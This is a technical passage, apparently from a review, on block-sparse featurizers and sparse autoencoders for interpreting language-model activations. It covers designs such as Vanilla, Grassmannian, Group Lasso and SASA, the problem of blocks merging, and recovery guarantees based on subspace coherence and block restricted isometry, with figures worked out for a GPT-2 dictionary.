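The prior is the same everywhere inside the ball, so it doesn't shrink the code. For a single orthonormal block, the best code is u if ‖u‖ exceeds √(2λ), and zero otherwise.

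The form of the penalty depends on the assumed distribution of active coordinates. Fel and colleagues note that replacing the uniform distribution over the ball with a Gaussian adds a penalty on squared length, and that a density falling exponentially with the block's length gives the group lasso penalty.

They also point out that V scales as R^b, so larger blocks have to improve the reconstruction more to be worth switching on. But V depends on the units of length, and in units where R = 1, the volume of the ball peaks at b = 5 and then falls. Comparing sets of active blocks after averaging over their coordinates removes this dependence. For a single orthonormal block, V is then replaced by V/(2πσ²)^(b/2), which has no units and rises with b as long as R exceeds roughly σ√b, the typical length of the noise inside the block. Larger blocks are therefore penalized more whenever the features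 stand out from the noise.

The argument justifies counting blocks when decoding with a known dictionary. It doesn't show that the dictionary with the lowest average block count is the true one, which is why the merging problem described below arises.

### Why the codes need both signs

Because a ReLU allows no negative coefficients, it would restrict a block's contributions to a cone, the set of points reachable by adding non-negative multiples of the atoms. For two perpendicular atoms, the cone is a quarter of the plane, so three quarters of a circle centred at the origin would lie outside it. For six, the cone contains only 1/64 of the directions in their span. JumpReLU has the same limitation. Extra atoms could cover the rest of the subspace, but covering all b dimensions with non-negative coefficients takes at least b + 1 atoms. Fel and colleagues therefore let coefficients take either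 sign and apply the threshold only to the block's length.

### Four designs

Practical designs only approximate the best set of active blocks. The three block-sparse featurizers of Fel and colleagues and the subspace-aware autoencoder (SASA) of Dalili and Mahdavi all use a linear encoder to compute b signed numbers for each block, select which blocks stay active based on the length of the vector those numbers form, and add up the active blocks' contributions with a linear decoder.

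The Vanilla featurizer keeps the s blocks with the longest codes. Its encoder and decoder are separate, so the directions that detect a block can differ from those that rebuild it. Fel and colleagues cap the overall size of each decoder block because code lengths could otherwise drift during training and distort the ranking of blocks.

The **Grassmannian** featurizer is named after the set of all b-dimensional subspaces of a space. Its atoms are orthonormal within each block, and its encoder is the transpose of the decoder times one learned scale factor. A block's score is therefore proportional to the length of the activation's projection onto the block's subspace. Gradient steps gradually erode the orthonormality, so the training code restores it every 20 steps.

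The **Group Lasso** featurizer uses the block soft-threshold, with a learned threshold for each block, and adds the group lasso penalty to the loss. The number of active blocks can vary between activations. To control the average number, Fel and colleagues apply the penalty only when the number of active blocks exceeds a target. A standard solver for the group lasso alternates between a gradient step on the reconstruction error and a soft-threshold. The encoder is equivalent to one iteration of this solver with learned weights. The earlier autoencoder of Theodosis and colleagues also computes a single iteration, but it ties the encoder to the decoder and trains on reconstruction error alone.

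Rarely selected blocks receive little training signal, so in all three designs Fel and colleagues also train the s highest-ranked unselected blocks to reconstruct the error that remains after the selected blocks' reconstruction.

**SASA** selects blocks as the Vanilla featurizer does, with what Dalili and Mahdavi call a Top-s gate. It adds a penalty on the rank of each block:

λ Σ ‖D_g E_g‖_*, summed over all G blocks

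Here E_g is the block's encoder, and D_g E_g is the d × d matrix that maps an activation to the block's contribution. The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions. Penalising this sum pushes small singular values to zero, much as an L1 penalty does with small coefficients. If the activations that reach a block have variance v along one of their principal directions, the best singular value there is 1 − λ/(2v), or zero when v is below λ/2. Training can therefore give each block a different rank, up to the block size b.

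The rank penalty also discourages splitting a feature between blocks. For the unit circle, with λ = 0.1 and one block active at a time, a single block spanning the plane has an average squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a total of 0.19. If two blocks each handle two opposite quarters of the circle, both must still span the plane, and the best total is 0.33. Without the penalty, both arrangements would reconstruct the circle perfectly. Dalili and Mahdavi prove more generally that a single block is optimal for an isolated spherical feature of any dimension b and radius t, provided λ is below t²/b.

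An invertible change of basis inside a block never changes the nuclear norm, but it can change the score that the gate uses. For example, doubling a block's encoder and halving its decoder doubles the block's score while leaving the reconstruction and the penalty unchanged. The theorem allows this rescaling, but the training runs rule it out by keeping the atoms at unit length.

The table summarises the choices. In every design, the analyst also fixes the number of blocks G and the block size b.

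| Design | Also fixed in advance | Learned | Blocks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | s; maximum size of decoder blocks | Encoder and decoder | The s longest codes |
| Grassmannian | s; orthonormal atoms; encoder tied to decoder | Subspaces and one scale factor | The s longest projections |
| Group Lasso | Target number of active blocks | Encoder, decoder and one threshold per block | Codes longer than their threshold |
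| SASA | s; unit-length atoms; weight of the rank penalty | Encoder, decoder and effective rank of each block | The s longest codes |

### Why large blocks invite merging

Suppose features A and B each have their own block, and we replace the two blocks with one that spans both subspaces. The new block can reconstruct everything the old ones could. One block is still active when only A or only B is present, but when both are present, one block is active instead of two. Merging can therefore lower the number of active blocks but never raise it. In the extreme case, a single block with b = d reconstructs every activation perfectly with only one active block, but we learn nothing about the features from it.

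This problem appeared in signal processing well before block-sparse featurizers. Rosenblum, Zelnik-Manor and Eldar (2010), in *Dictionary Optimization for Block-Sparse Representations*, tried to learn both the atoms and their grouping from data. Their algorithm starts with every atom in its own block and repeatedly merges the two blocks that fire together most often. In their small example, four signals use 2, 1, 2 and 2 of four atoms, for a total of seven active blocks. Two merges reduce the total to four, one per signal. The algorithm keeps merging even blocks that never fire together, because the next round of fitting can then use more atoms for the same number of active blocks. Rosenblum and colleagues write that "merging is always beneficial", and only a maximum block size set by the user stops the process.

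The group lasso has the same weakness. The penalty for two perpendicular contributions of length 1 is 2λ if they are in separate blocks but only 1.414λ if they share one. If only one contribution is present, the penalty is λ either way. Huang and Zhang likewise observe that the group lasso favours large groups in regression with groups of unequal size.

A cap on the block size limits merging but does not prevent it. If b = 3, a one-dimensional feature leaves two dimensions of its block free, which other features can occupy. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw this when they trained a Grassmannian featurizer with b = 3 on synthetic data in which half of the features were one-dimensional. Some blocks held up to three of these features.

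One remedy is to offer blocks of several sizes and penalize the larger ones more, but the extra penalty can bring back the tiling that blocks were meant to prevent. Suppose two-dimensional blocks are penalized 20% more than one-dimensional ones. A point on the unit circle then has a penalty of 1.2λ in a two-dimensional block, compared with an average of 1.27λ for two perpendicular one-dimensional blocks. With three evenly spaced one-dimensional blocks, however, the average falls to 1.10λ, so splitting the circle gives a lower penalty. However small the extra penalty is, a large enough number of evenly spaced one-dimensional blocks will have a lower average penalty than the two-dimensional block.

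Jerpelea and Ananthram trained a featurizer with 128 one-dimensional, 38 two-dimensional and 90 three-dimensional blocks. When they ranked blocks by length alone, the three-dimensional blocks were selected too often and absorbed most of the one-dimensional features. When they divided each length by √b, where b is the block's dimension, the one-dimensional blocks were selected too often. Subtracting an amount proportional to b failed in a similar way. Optimization was also an obstacle. They calculated that a correct assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss than equal-sized blocks, but training did not reach it, apparently because moving a feature from one block to another raises the loss for a long time before lowering it.

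### Rank penalties and description length

SASA's rank penalty only partly prevents merging. Suppose A's block has room for one more direction, and B often occurs together with A. Without a rank penalty, the block can learn B's direction with no added penalty, even if B already has its own block. With the penalty, this second copy must reduce the error by at least as much as it increases the penalty. But moving B entirely into A's block doesn't increase the penalty, because the singular values have the same sum in one block as in two.

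Dalili and Mahdavi tested the penalty on synthetic activations whose features had between one and eight dimensions, using blocks of size 10. They measured a block's effective rank as the number of leading singular values whose squares make up 90% of the total. The penalty cut the average effective rank from 7.1 to 4.2 in blocks matched to one-dimensional features, but only from 8.1 to 7.9 in blocks matched to eight-dimensional features. The share of variance explained fell from 98.3% to 97.2%. The penalty therefore adapts the rank to the feature, but blocks for one-dimensional features still had about three dimensions too many.

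Fel and colleagues approach the problem through description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy. It has four parts:

- the list of active blocks, which takes log₂ of the number of ways to choose s blocks out of G;
- the coordinates within the active blocks;
- the remaining error;
- the dictionary itself, whose cost is spread over all n activations.

Blocks shorten the list of active elements. Identifying 20 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 179 bits, while identifying 120 separate atoms out of 24,576 takes about 1,090. Larger blocks also leave less error, but the code must include all b coordinates of every active block, even when fewer would represent the feature. A coordinate with variance v takes ½ log₂(v/δ) bits, where δ is the permitted squared error.

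Merging two features into one block can lengthen the description because both coordinates must be encoded whenever either feature is active. Suppose two one-dimensional features are equally common, each has variance 1 when active, and δ = 0.01. If they never occur together, encoding the active feature's coordinate takes 3.3 bits with separate blocks, while a merged block needs 5.6 bits for its two coordinates, each with variance 0.5. If they always occur together, merging adds no bits for the coordinates and saves the roughly 9 bits needed to name a second block. With these numbers, merging shortens the description once both features are present in more than about a fifth of the cases where at least one is.

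Fel and colleagues use description length to compare 288 trained featurizers and choose one block size for the whole dictionary, not as a training objective. It can therefore rule out blocks that are too large on average, but it cannot split a particular block that merges separate features. Description length also separates features differently from Engels and colleagues' definition of irreducibility. If latitude and longitude are independent but always appear together, they are two features under that definition, while the shortest description puts them in one block.

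## How much overlap between subspaces recovery can tolerate

Group penalties remove the incentive to split a feature, but a method must still identify which features are present in a given activation. Even when the dictionary contains exactly the right subspaces, the active ones can interfere with each other and make an inactive one look active. How much they can interfere depends mainly on how much the subspaces overlap. The theorems below concern identifying the active subspaces (support recovery) when the dictionary is correct and there is no noise.

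### Measuring overlap

Eldar and colleagues describe a dictionary of unit-length atoms with three numbers:

- **Coherence**, c, is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms.
- **Block-coherence**, μ_B, is the largest singular value of D_gᵀD_h over all pairs of different blocks g and h, divided by the block size b.
- **Sub-coherence**, ν, is the largest absolute cosine between two atoms in the same block.

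The b × b matrix D_gᵀD_h contains the cosines between the atoms of one block and those of the other. If the atoms are orthonormal within each block, ν is zero and the matrix's largest singular value is the largest cosine between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. This cosine is the subspace overlap μ, so μ = bμ_B. Engels and colleagues use the same quantity in their version of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that activations are sparse sums of many more than d low-dimensional features whose subspaces overlap only slightly.

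Dividing by b keeps μ_B no larger than c, but it can make close subspaces look distant. Two identical six-dimensional subspaces have a block-coherence of only 1/6. The undivided overlap μ is easier to interpret because it is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for subspaces that share a direction.

Dictionaries with the same coherence can have different values of μ. In the earlier example of two planes with cosines of 0.3 between their atoms, μ is 0.6. If each atom overlapped with just one atom in the other plane, μ would be only 0.3 with the same coherence. With orthonormal blocks, μ can be anywhere between c and bc, but cannot exceed 1.

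Eldar and Bölcskei (2008) point out in *Block-Sparsity* that μ does not depend on the basis inside a block, and that any block of linearly independent atoms can be made orthonormal without changing which blocks are active.

### Two ways to find the active blocks

Block orthogonal matching pursuit selects one block at a time:

1. Start with a residual r equal to the activation x.
2. Score each block by ‖D_gᵀr‖. For orthonormal atoms, this is the length of the residual's projection onto the block's subspace. Select the block with the highest score.
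3. Refit the coordinates of all selected blocks together by least squares, and let r be the part of x that they leave unexplained.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing is left.

Refitting makes the residual perpendicular to every selected subspace, so the method never selects the same block twice. Block matching pursuit, a variant that needs less computation, skips the refit and subtracts only the residual's projection onto the latest block.

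The mixed L2/L1 programme finds all the coordinates at once:

minimise Σ ‖z_g‖ subject to Dz = x

This is the group lasso penalty with exact reconstruction required. The problem is convex, so standard software can find its minimum, but we still need to prove that the minimum is the true code.

### The recovery condition

For orthonormal blocks, Eldar and colleagues prove that both methods recover every activation with s active blocks if

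s < (1 + 1/μ)/2

or equivalently (2s − 1)μ < 1. Two active blocks require an overlap below 1/3, five require one below 1/9, and twenty require one below 1/39. Under this condition, block orthogonal matching pursuit finishes in at most s steps.

The reason is easiest to see in the first step of the pursuit. Let t be the length of the longest active contribution. Each of the other s − 1 active blocks can cancel at most μt of this block's signal, so its score is at least t − (s − 1)μt. An inactive block has no signal of its own, and the s active blocks can together give it a score of at most sμt. The longest active block therefore beats every inactive block if

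sμ < 1 − (s − 1)μ

which is the condition of the theorem. Some other active block may score even higher, but selecting it is also correct. After the refit, the residual is still a sum of vectors from the active subspaces, so the same comparison applies at the next step.

With μ = 0.087 and six active blocks, the longest active block scores at least 0.565t and an inactive block scores at most 0.522t. With seven active blocks, these bounds become 0.478t and 0.609t, so they no longer guarantee that an active block scores highest. The pursuit might still succeed, because interference is rarely as large as the bounds allow.

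The proof for the L2/L1 programme uses the same ratio. Take any rival code that also reproduces x, and fit each of its contributions by least squares using only the truly active blocks. Contributions from active blocks stay as they are. A contribution of length ℓ from an inactive block becomes a set of coordinates whose block lengths add up to at most

ℓ · sμ / (1 − (s − 1)μ)

which is less than ℓ under the condition. The fitted coordinates add up to the true code, because the fit reproduces x exactly. The true code therefore has a smaller total length than the rival.

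The guarantee holds however weak some of the active features are, because once the pursuit has selected the strong blocks, the refit removes their interference with the weak ones. An encoder that scores all blocks by projection in a single pass lacks this protection, as the earlier example of blocks A, B and C showed. By the same reasoning as above, it is certain to select the right blocks if (2s − 1)μ is smaller than the ratio of the shortest active contribution to the longest. With two active blocks and μ = 0.2, (2s − 1)μ is 0.6, so the pursuit always succeeds, but the one-pass encoder is guaranteed to succeed only if the weaker contribution is more than 60% as long as the stronger one.

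Block matching pursuit also selects only active blocks under this condition, but without the refit it may need to select the same block several times. Eldar and colleagues show that each step removes at least a fraction (1 − (s − 1)μ)/s of the residual's squared length. For six active blocks with μ = 0.087, this minimum is about 9% per step.

If the atoms within a block are not orthonormal, the condition becomes

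(2s − 1) bμ_B < 1 − (b − 1)ν

The right side falls quickly as the atoms in a block become more similar. For blocks of six atoms, it reaches zero at a sub-coherence of 0.2, and the theorem then doesn't guarantee recovery even for a single active block. This results from the choice of atoms, since replacing them with an orthonormal basis of the same subspace restores the simpler condition. Among the block-based designs described earlier, only the Grassmannian featurizer keeps its atoms orthonormal within blocks. For the others, an analyst would first have to orthonormalise each decoder block to apply the stronger form of the theorem.

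Eldar and colleagues also ran simulations with random dictionaries, one with 400 atoms in 40 dimensions and blocks of four, and one with 160 atoms in 80 dimensions and blocks of eight. Block orthogonal matching pursuit recovered the code much more often than ordinary orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects single atoms. Orthonormalising the blocks helped only slightly. Block pursuit with orthonormal blocks also clearly outperformed the L2/L1 programme, although the theorem gives both the same guarantee.

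### The smallest overlap that many subspaces can have

If a dictionary has more atoms than the activation width d, its blocks cannot all be perpendicular to each other, so μ has a positive minimum that depends on d, the number of blocks and their size. This minimum can be derived from the projection matrices P_g = D_g D_gᵀ.

Add up all G of them and call the sum S. Each P_g has trace b, so S has trace Gb. The trace of a symmetric matrix is the sum of its d eigenvalues, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. Therefore

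trace(S²) ≥ (Gb)²/d

Multiplying out S² gives another expression for the same trace. The G terms in which a projection multiplies itself contribute b each. The other G(G − 1) terms are of the form trace(P_g P_h), which is the sum of the squared singular values of D_gᵀD_h. There are b of these, none larger than μ², so

trace(S²) ≤ Gb + G(G − 1)bμ²

Combining the two inequalities gives

μ² ≥ (Gb − d) / (d(G − 1))

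Calderbank, Thompson and Xie (2013), in *On Block Coherence of Frames*, review this bound and its links to packing subspaces as far apart as possible. For b = 1 it is the Welch bound, a standard limit on how far apart lines can be. Iverson and O (2025), in *Dimension-counting bounds for equi-isoclinic subspaces*, state exactly when subspaces reach the bound. The projections onto the subspaces must add up to a multiple of the identity matrix, so that the dictionary covers all directions evenly. The angle between a vector in one subspace and any other subspace must also be the same for all vectors and all pairs of subspaces.

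These papers do not apply the bound to neural networks, so the figures that follow are new calculations. They use the size of one of the dictionaries that Dalili and Mahdavi trained on GPT-2, with d = 768, b = 6 and G = 4,096. The bound gives

μ² ≥ (24,576 − 768) / (768 × 4,095) ≈ 0.00757

so μ is at least 0.087. The recovery condition then requires s < 6.25. Even if training arranged the subspaces as well as geometry allows, the theorem could guarantee recovery for at most 6 active blocks, which together have 36 coordinates. For 24,576 single atoms in the same space, the smallest possible overlap is 0.0355, and the guarantee extends to at most 14 active atoms.

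The training run kept 20 blocks active, more than three times the number that the theorem can cover. Dalili and Mahdavi assume s < (1 + 1/μ)/2 in their model of activations. That assumption concerns the network's true features, which may be fewer or smaller than the blocks in the dictionary, so the training settings do not contradict it. But it is very restrictive. For 20 features to be active at once in 768 dimensions, the overlap would have to be below 1/39, and the bound then allows at most 139 six-dimensional features, only 11 more than the 128 that would fit with no overlap. If every feature were one-dimensional, at most 1,550 would fit, about twice the number of dimensions. Neither number is close to the "many more than d" features of the superposition hypothesis.

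Real dictionaries are unlikely to reach the minimum overlap, which is roughly √(b/d) for large dictionaries. Calderbank and colleagues analysed random subspaces in the limit where b and d grow in proportion, and found that the largest overlap stays within about 2.3 times that value. For b = 6 and d = 768, this would put the largest overlap at about 0.2. With blocks as small as six, the largest of more than eight million pairwise overlaps is probably somewhat higher, nearer 0.3. In either case, the theorem would cover only two active blocks.

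Structured arrangements do much better. Calderbank and colleagues build dictionaries by joining several orthonormal bases of the whole space, each divided into blocks. The overlap in such a dictionary is at least √(b/d), and their constructions reach this bound for suitable dimensions. In the GPT-2 example, the bound is 0.088, only slightly above the general minimum, and a dictionary with this overlap would still guarantee recovery with six active blocks.

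The trace bound is weak when there are few subspaces or when they are very large. If b is more than half of d, any two subspaces share a direction and μ is 1, but the trace bound is below 1. Iverson and O prove that μ is also at least 1/⌊d/b⌋, which equals 1 in this case. Their bound is only 1/128 in the GPT-2 example, and it improves on the trace bound only in extreme cases, such as when d/b is below 2 or the dictionary has barely more blocks than would fit without overlap.

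### What larger blocks cost

When the dictionary has many more atoms than dimensions, the smallest overlap is close to √(b/d), and the largest number of active blocks that the theorem can cover is about

½(1 + √(d/b))

The number of features therefore falls roughly as 1/√b. Each feature has b coordinates, so the total number of coordinates rises roughly as √b. Once the dictionary is large, adding more blocks makes little difference because the minimum overlap barely changes.

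The table shows the exact limits for 24,576 atoms in 768 dimensions, again assuming the best conceivable arrangement. The last column shows how many b-dimensional features the single-atom theorem could cover if each feature needs b of the 14 atoms.

| Block size b | Blocks G | Smallest μ | Active blocks covered | Active coordinates | Features covered without grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,576 | 0.036 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
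| 2 | 12,288 | 0.050 | 10 | 20 | 7 |
| 3 | 8,192 | 0.062 | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| 4 | 6,144 | 0.071 | 7 | 28 | 3 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 0.087 | 6 | 36 | 2 |
| 12 | 2,048 | 0.123 | 4 | 48 | 1 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 0.174 | 3 | 72 | 0 |

Whether larger blocks help depends on how many dimensions the features have. If the features have six dimensions, grouping the atoms raises the limit from two features to six. If they have only one, giving each feature a six-dimensional block lowers the limit from 14 to six, because the five unused dimensions of each block still overlap with other blocks. Choosing a large block size to be safe therefore weakens the guarantee for lower-dimensional features.

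Grouping the atoms of a dictionary into blocks can raise the limit on active atoms by as much as a factor of b. Eldar and colleagues give an example that joins two orthonormal bases. One is the coordinate axes, and the other is a Fourier basis of d/b dimensions with each entry replaced by that entry times the b × b identity matrix. Each atom in one basis overlaps with only one atom in each block of the other, so the coherence and the subspace overlap are both √(b/d). The condition for single atoms then requires fewer than (1 + √(d/b))/2 active atoms. The condition for blocks sets the same limit on active blocks, each of which can have b active atoms. Eldar and colleagues caution that dictionaries with such large gains are hard to design, and that cutting a random Gaussian dictionary into blocks generally won't produce one.

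### Redundant atoms and uneven overlap

The theorem of Eldar and colleagues requires the atoms in each block to be linearly independent. *Block-Sparse Recovery via Convex Optimization* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2011) drops this requirement and also allows blocks of different sizes. The motivation was face recognition, where photographs of one person in the same pose under different lighting lie close to a nine-dimensional subspace. A block made up of all the training photographs of one person often has far more than nine atoms.

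With redundant atoms, many different coordinates give the same contribution, so no method can recover the coordinates themselves. Elhamifar and Vidal aim only to recover the active blocks and the vector that each contributes. They measure overlap by the smallest angle between two subspaces, whose cosine is μ, and compare two convex programmes. One is the L2/L1 programme, which minimises the total length of the coordinates. The other minimises the total length of the contributions:

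minimise Σ ‖D_g z_g‖ subject to Dz = x

The condition for this second programme is again (2s − 1)μ < 1, whatever atoms each block contains. This makes sense because the penalty depends on the length of each contribution, which is the same whichever atoms represent it.

This is useful for autoencoders whose blocks have spare capacity. For instance, SASA's rank penalty can leave a block of ten atoms with an effective rank of about four. The relevant subspace is then the one the block uses, which may overlap with other subspaces much less than the full ten-dimensional spans overlap with each other.

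The programme that penalises coordinates is more sensitive to the atoms. When the atoms in each block are independent, it succeeds if

(2s − 1)μ < (1 − ε)/(1 + ε)

Here ε is the smallest number such that, for every z, the squared length of D_g z lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times that of z. When the atoms are orthonormal, ε = 0 and the condition is the same as that of Eldar and colleagues. For other atoms, either condition can be the less strict one. For example, the earlier condition gives no guarantee for six atoms whose pairwise cosines are all 0.2 or −0.2, but with suitable signs ε is only 0.45 and the right side is 0.38. Recovery of a single active block is then guaranteed for any overlap below 0.38.

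Elhamifar and Vidal also address the fact that μ reflects only the worst pair of subspaces. They define the cumulative subspace coherence ζ_s as the largest total overlap between one subspace and any s others. When the penalty is on contributions, recovery succeeds if

ζ_s + ζ_{s−1} < 1

Since ζ_s is never more than sμ, this condition holds whenever the simpler one does. It can be much less strict if only a few pairs of subspaces are close. For example, if one pair has an overlap of 0.3 and every other pair has 0.05, the condition in terms of μ holds for at most two active blocks, because it uses 0.3 as the overlap for every pair. The cumulative condition holds for up to five.

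The cumulative condition helps when only a few pairs of subspaces overlap heavily, but it cannot raise the limits in the table, which come from how many subspaces the dictionary packs into the activation space. The trace argument gives a lower bound on the average squared overlap over all pairs, not only on the largest, so at least one subspace has an average squared overlap with the others at or above that bound. If the dictionary has more than s² other blocks, the s largest overlaps of this subspace add up to at least s times the minimum value of μ. The cumulative condition therefore also covers at most six active blocks in the GPT-2 example.

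In tests on photographs of 38 people, penalising contributions almost always gave better recognition than penalising coordinates. With only nine training photographs per person, just enough to span the subspace, the recognition rate was 5% to 10% higher. The difference shrank with more photographs.

### Sufficient but not necessary

The condition (2s − 1)μ < 1 cannot be improved if μ is all that one knows about a dictionary. Four unit vectors pointing from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners add up to zero, and any two have a cosine of −1/3. Replacing each vector with a plane, as in the Fourier example, gives four planes in six dimensions with an overlap of exactly 1/3. With s = 2, (2s − 1)μ is exactly 1, so the condition just fails. A vector built from the first two planes can equal a vector built from the other two, so no method can determine which pair is active. The same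 construction works for any s, with 2s vectors that have pairwise cosines of −1/(2s − 1).

Most dictionaries with the same μ have no such coincidence among their subspaces, or have it only for a few combinations of blocks. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Elhamifar and Vidal give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for their convex programmes. It requires that, whenever a non-zero vector can be built both from a set of s blocks and from the remaining blocks, building it from the s blocks has the lower penalty. Nobody can check this for every set of blocks and every vector in a realistic dictionary.

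Simulations show that the condition on μ can be stricter than recovery requires. Elhamifar and Vidal generated 40 random four-dimensional subspaces in 100 dimensions and averaged the errors over 20,000 trials for each number of active blocks. A typical pair of these subspaces has an overlap of about 0.3, so the largest overlap among the 780 pairs is almost certainly above 1/3. The condition then guarantees recovery for only one active block. In the experiments with independent atoms, however, the programme that penalises coordinates deteriorated markedly only beyond three active blocks, and the one that penalises contributions worked well over a wider range.

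The gap exists because the condition covers the worst choice of active blocks and the worst coordinates within them. The proof allows for every active block interfering at full strength and in the same direction. With 20 active blocks making contributions of equal length and μ = 0.087, an inactive block could score 1.74 times that length. If the interfering vectors pointed in unrelated directions, the score would typically be about 0.4 times that length. Conditions based on the block restricted isometry, such as those in *Sharp Sufficient Conditions for Stable Recovery of Block Sparse Signals* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), apply to whole sets of blocks instead of pairs. Typical-case results exclude the rare bad sets. Noise makes the requirements stricter, and *Recovery of Block-Sparse Representations from Noisy Observations via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2011) adds requirements on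 the signal and the error to those on the dictionary.

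## How activation width and noise limit the number of active features

The GPT-2 example keeps 20 blocks active, but the worst-case overlap condition covers at most six. Theorems about whole sets of blocks account for interference that partly cancels, so they allow the number of active blocks to grow almost in proportion to the width d, rather than to its square root.

### Block restricted isometry

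Eldar and Mishali (2008), in *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces*, measure how much a dictionary distorts the length of block-sparse codes. Let δ_s be the smallest number for which every code z with at most s non-zero blocks satisfies

(1 − δ_s)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ_s)‖z‖²

The dictionary has the block restricted isometry property if δ_s is below 1. If δ_2s is below 1, the uniqueness condition given earlier holds, and each activation has at most one block s-sparse code. Finding that code efficiently takes a stronger condition. If

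δ_2s < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414

then the mixed L2/L1 programme recovers every block s-sparse code exactly.

To prove this, suppose the programme returns z + h instead of the true code z. Both codes give the same activation, so Dh = 0. The returned code has no greater total length than z, so the blocks of h outside the true support have a total length no greater than that of the blocks inside it. Eldar and Mishali sort the outside blocks by length into batches of s. Because D nearly preserves lengths, it also keeps different batches nearly perpendicular, so the batches cannot cancel each other. If δ_2s is below 0.414, Dh can be zero only if h is zero.

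Blocks help because the condition has to hold for fewer sets of atoms. One of Eldar and Mishali's examples has six atoms in four dimensions. Up to scale, they are (−1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 3, 1) in the first block, (0, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 0) in the second, and (0, 0, 0, −1) and (1, 3, 1, 1) in the third. The activation (1, 2, 1, 1) is the second atom plus twice the fourth, and also the sixth atom plus the third. An activation can therefore have more than one code with two non-zero coefficients. Requiring both coefficients to be in the same block makes the code unique. The constant for two blocks is 0.966, which is low enough for uniqueness but far too high for the recovery theorem to apply.

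### How much width a random dictionary needs

Nobody can check every set of blocks in a large dictionary, so theorists usually draw the dictionary at random and bound the probability that any set fails. A fixed set of s blocks has sb atoms, and random atoms are nearly perpendicular once d is a sufficiently large multiple of sb. The chance of failure then falls exponentially with d. There are at most (eG/s)^s sets of s blocks, so making all of them succeed adds a term proportional to the logarithm of that number. The required width grows in proportion to

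sb + s log(G/s)

The first term is the width needed to recover the coordinates within the active blocks, and the second is the width needed to identify those blocks. Without blocks, the sb active atoms could be anywhere among the Gb atoms, so the required width grows as sb log(G/s). Grouping the atoms removes the factor of b from the search term.

For s = 20, b = 6 and G = 4,096, the formula gives 120 + 106 = 226 dimensions with blocks and 639 without. Both are below 768, but neither is an actual requirement because the calculation leaves out the constants. The first is too small, since unique codes require d ≥ 2sb = 240. With fewer dimensions, any 40 blocks contain more atoms than dimensions, so some nontrivial combination of those atoms sums to zero. The comparison shows only that blocks reduce the required width by a factor of about three.

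No method that stably estimates all approximately sparse codes can improve on this growth rate when every coefficient in an active block may be non-zero. *Sparse Group Lasso* (Cai, Zhang and Zhou, 2019) proves that a lower bound for such methods also grows as sb + s log(G/s).

The formula looks much more favourable than the overlap condition because the overlaps in a random set of blocks point in unrelated directions, so they don't add up in full. Two random blocks overlap by roughly √(b/d). The overlap condition multiplies this by about 2s, so the width it requires grows as s²b. The total distortion in a random set of s blocks is closer to √(sb/d), and keeping that small requires a width proportional to sb.

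With the constants restored, the theorem does not cover the example either. Eldar and Mishali use a standard bound on the singular values of Gaussian matrices. For 20 active blocks, the bound must hold for all 3 × 10⁹⁶ sets of 40 blocks, so it guarantees recovery only when d is above about 37,000. The overlap condition would require an even larger width, around 100,000 for a random dictionary. A tighter bound would not help at d = 768, because the isometry condition itself fails there. Even a single typical set of 40 random blocks would need about 5,100 dimensions for its isometry constant to fall below 0.414.

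Simulations are more encouraging. Huang and Zhang used a random dictionary with 128 blocks of four atoms, 16 of them active, and a width of 192. That width is about twice the 97 given by the formula, and the group lasso recovered the code almost perfectly. In the GPT-2 example, the width of 768 is 3.4 times the formula's value, so 20 active blocks could probably be recovered with a random dictionary of that size, although no theorem here guarantees it.

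A language model's width is fixed, though, and its dictionary is not random, because training determines the features' directions. Training might place features that often occur together further apart than random directions would be, or it might give related features similar directions. The random-dictionary results show how many active blocks a given width can support, but not whether a particular network's dictionary supports that many.

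### What noise does to the code

If the noise has length at most η, Eldar and Mishali minimise the same total block length among all codes whose reconstruction error is at most η. Under the same condition on δ_2s, the error in the recovered code is at most

Aη + BR/√s

where R is the total length of the true code's blocks beyond the s longest. The bound therefore also covers codes that are only approximately block-sparse. For δ_2s = 0.2, A is 8.5 and B is 3.1. At 0.4, just below the limit, A has grown to 138.

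This bound allows for noise in the worst possible direction. Huang and Zhang obtain a smaller error for random noise. If each of the d directions has independent noise of variance σ², the group lasso's squared error is of order

σ²(sb + s log G)

under a condition similar to block restricted isometry. For the ordinary lasso, which uses an L1 penalty, it is σ²q log(Gb), where q is the number of non-zero coefficients. With 20 full blocks of six, the two expressions are 286σ² and 1,213σ², again without constants.

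The advantage comes from how noise accumulates inside a block. Noise in one block's subspace has a typical length of σ√b, and the largest such length among G blocks is at most about σ(√b + √(2 log G)), or 6.5σ in the example. Among 24,576 single atoms, the largest noise coefficient is about 4.5σ. The block threshold is higher, but a feature with six equal coordinates of size a has length 2.45a, so it stands out once a exceeds 2.7σ, compared with 4.5σ for separate atoms.

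A small error in the code doesn't guarantee that the right blocks are active. A weak block can vanish, or a false one can appear, without adding much error. Wimalajeewa, Eldar and Varshney (2013), in *Subspace Recovery from Structured Union of Subspaces*, therefore study the selection of blocks directly. They analyse maximum likelihood decoding, which compares every possible set of blocks. It is too slow for practical use but serves as a benchmark. For random measurements, it selects the right set reliably if

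d > sb + (C/SNR) log(G − s)

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio of the weakest active block and C is a constant. A block's signal-to-noise ratio can be b times that of its coordinates or more, so grouping reduces the second term by a factor of about b.

Since the activation width d is fixed in a network, the formula limits how weak a feature can be and still be recovered. In the example, the active coordinates take up 120 of the 768 dimensions, which leaves 648 for the search term. If 60 blocks were active, only 408 would remain, and the weakest block would need a signal-to-noise ratio about 1.6 times as high. For an autoencoder, noise means everything in the activation that the dictionary doesn't represent, which may not be random in the way the formula assumes.

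### When grouping makes recovery worse

Huang and Zhang's results favour the group lasso only when the signal has "strong group sparsity", meaning that a few groups cover the non-zero coefficients without including many zeros. The penalty has to be strong enough to suppress noise in whole groups, which creates a bias that grows with the number of coefficients in the active groups, even when some of those coefficients aren't needed.

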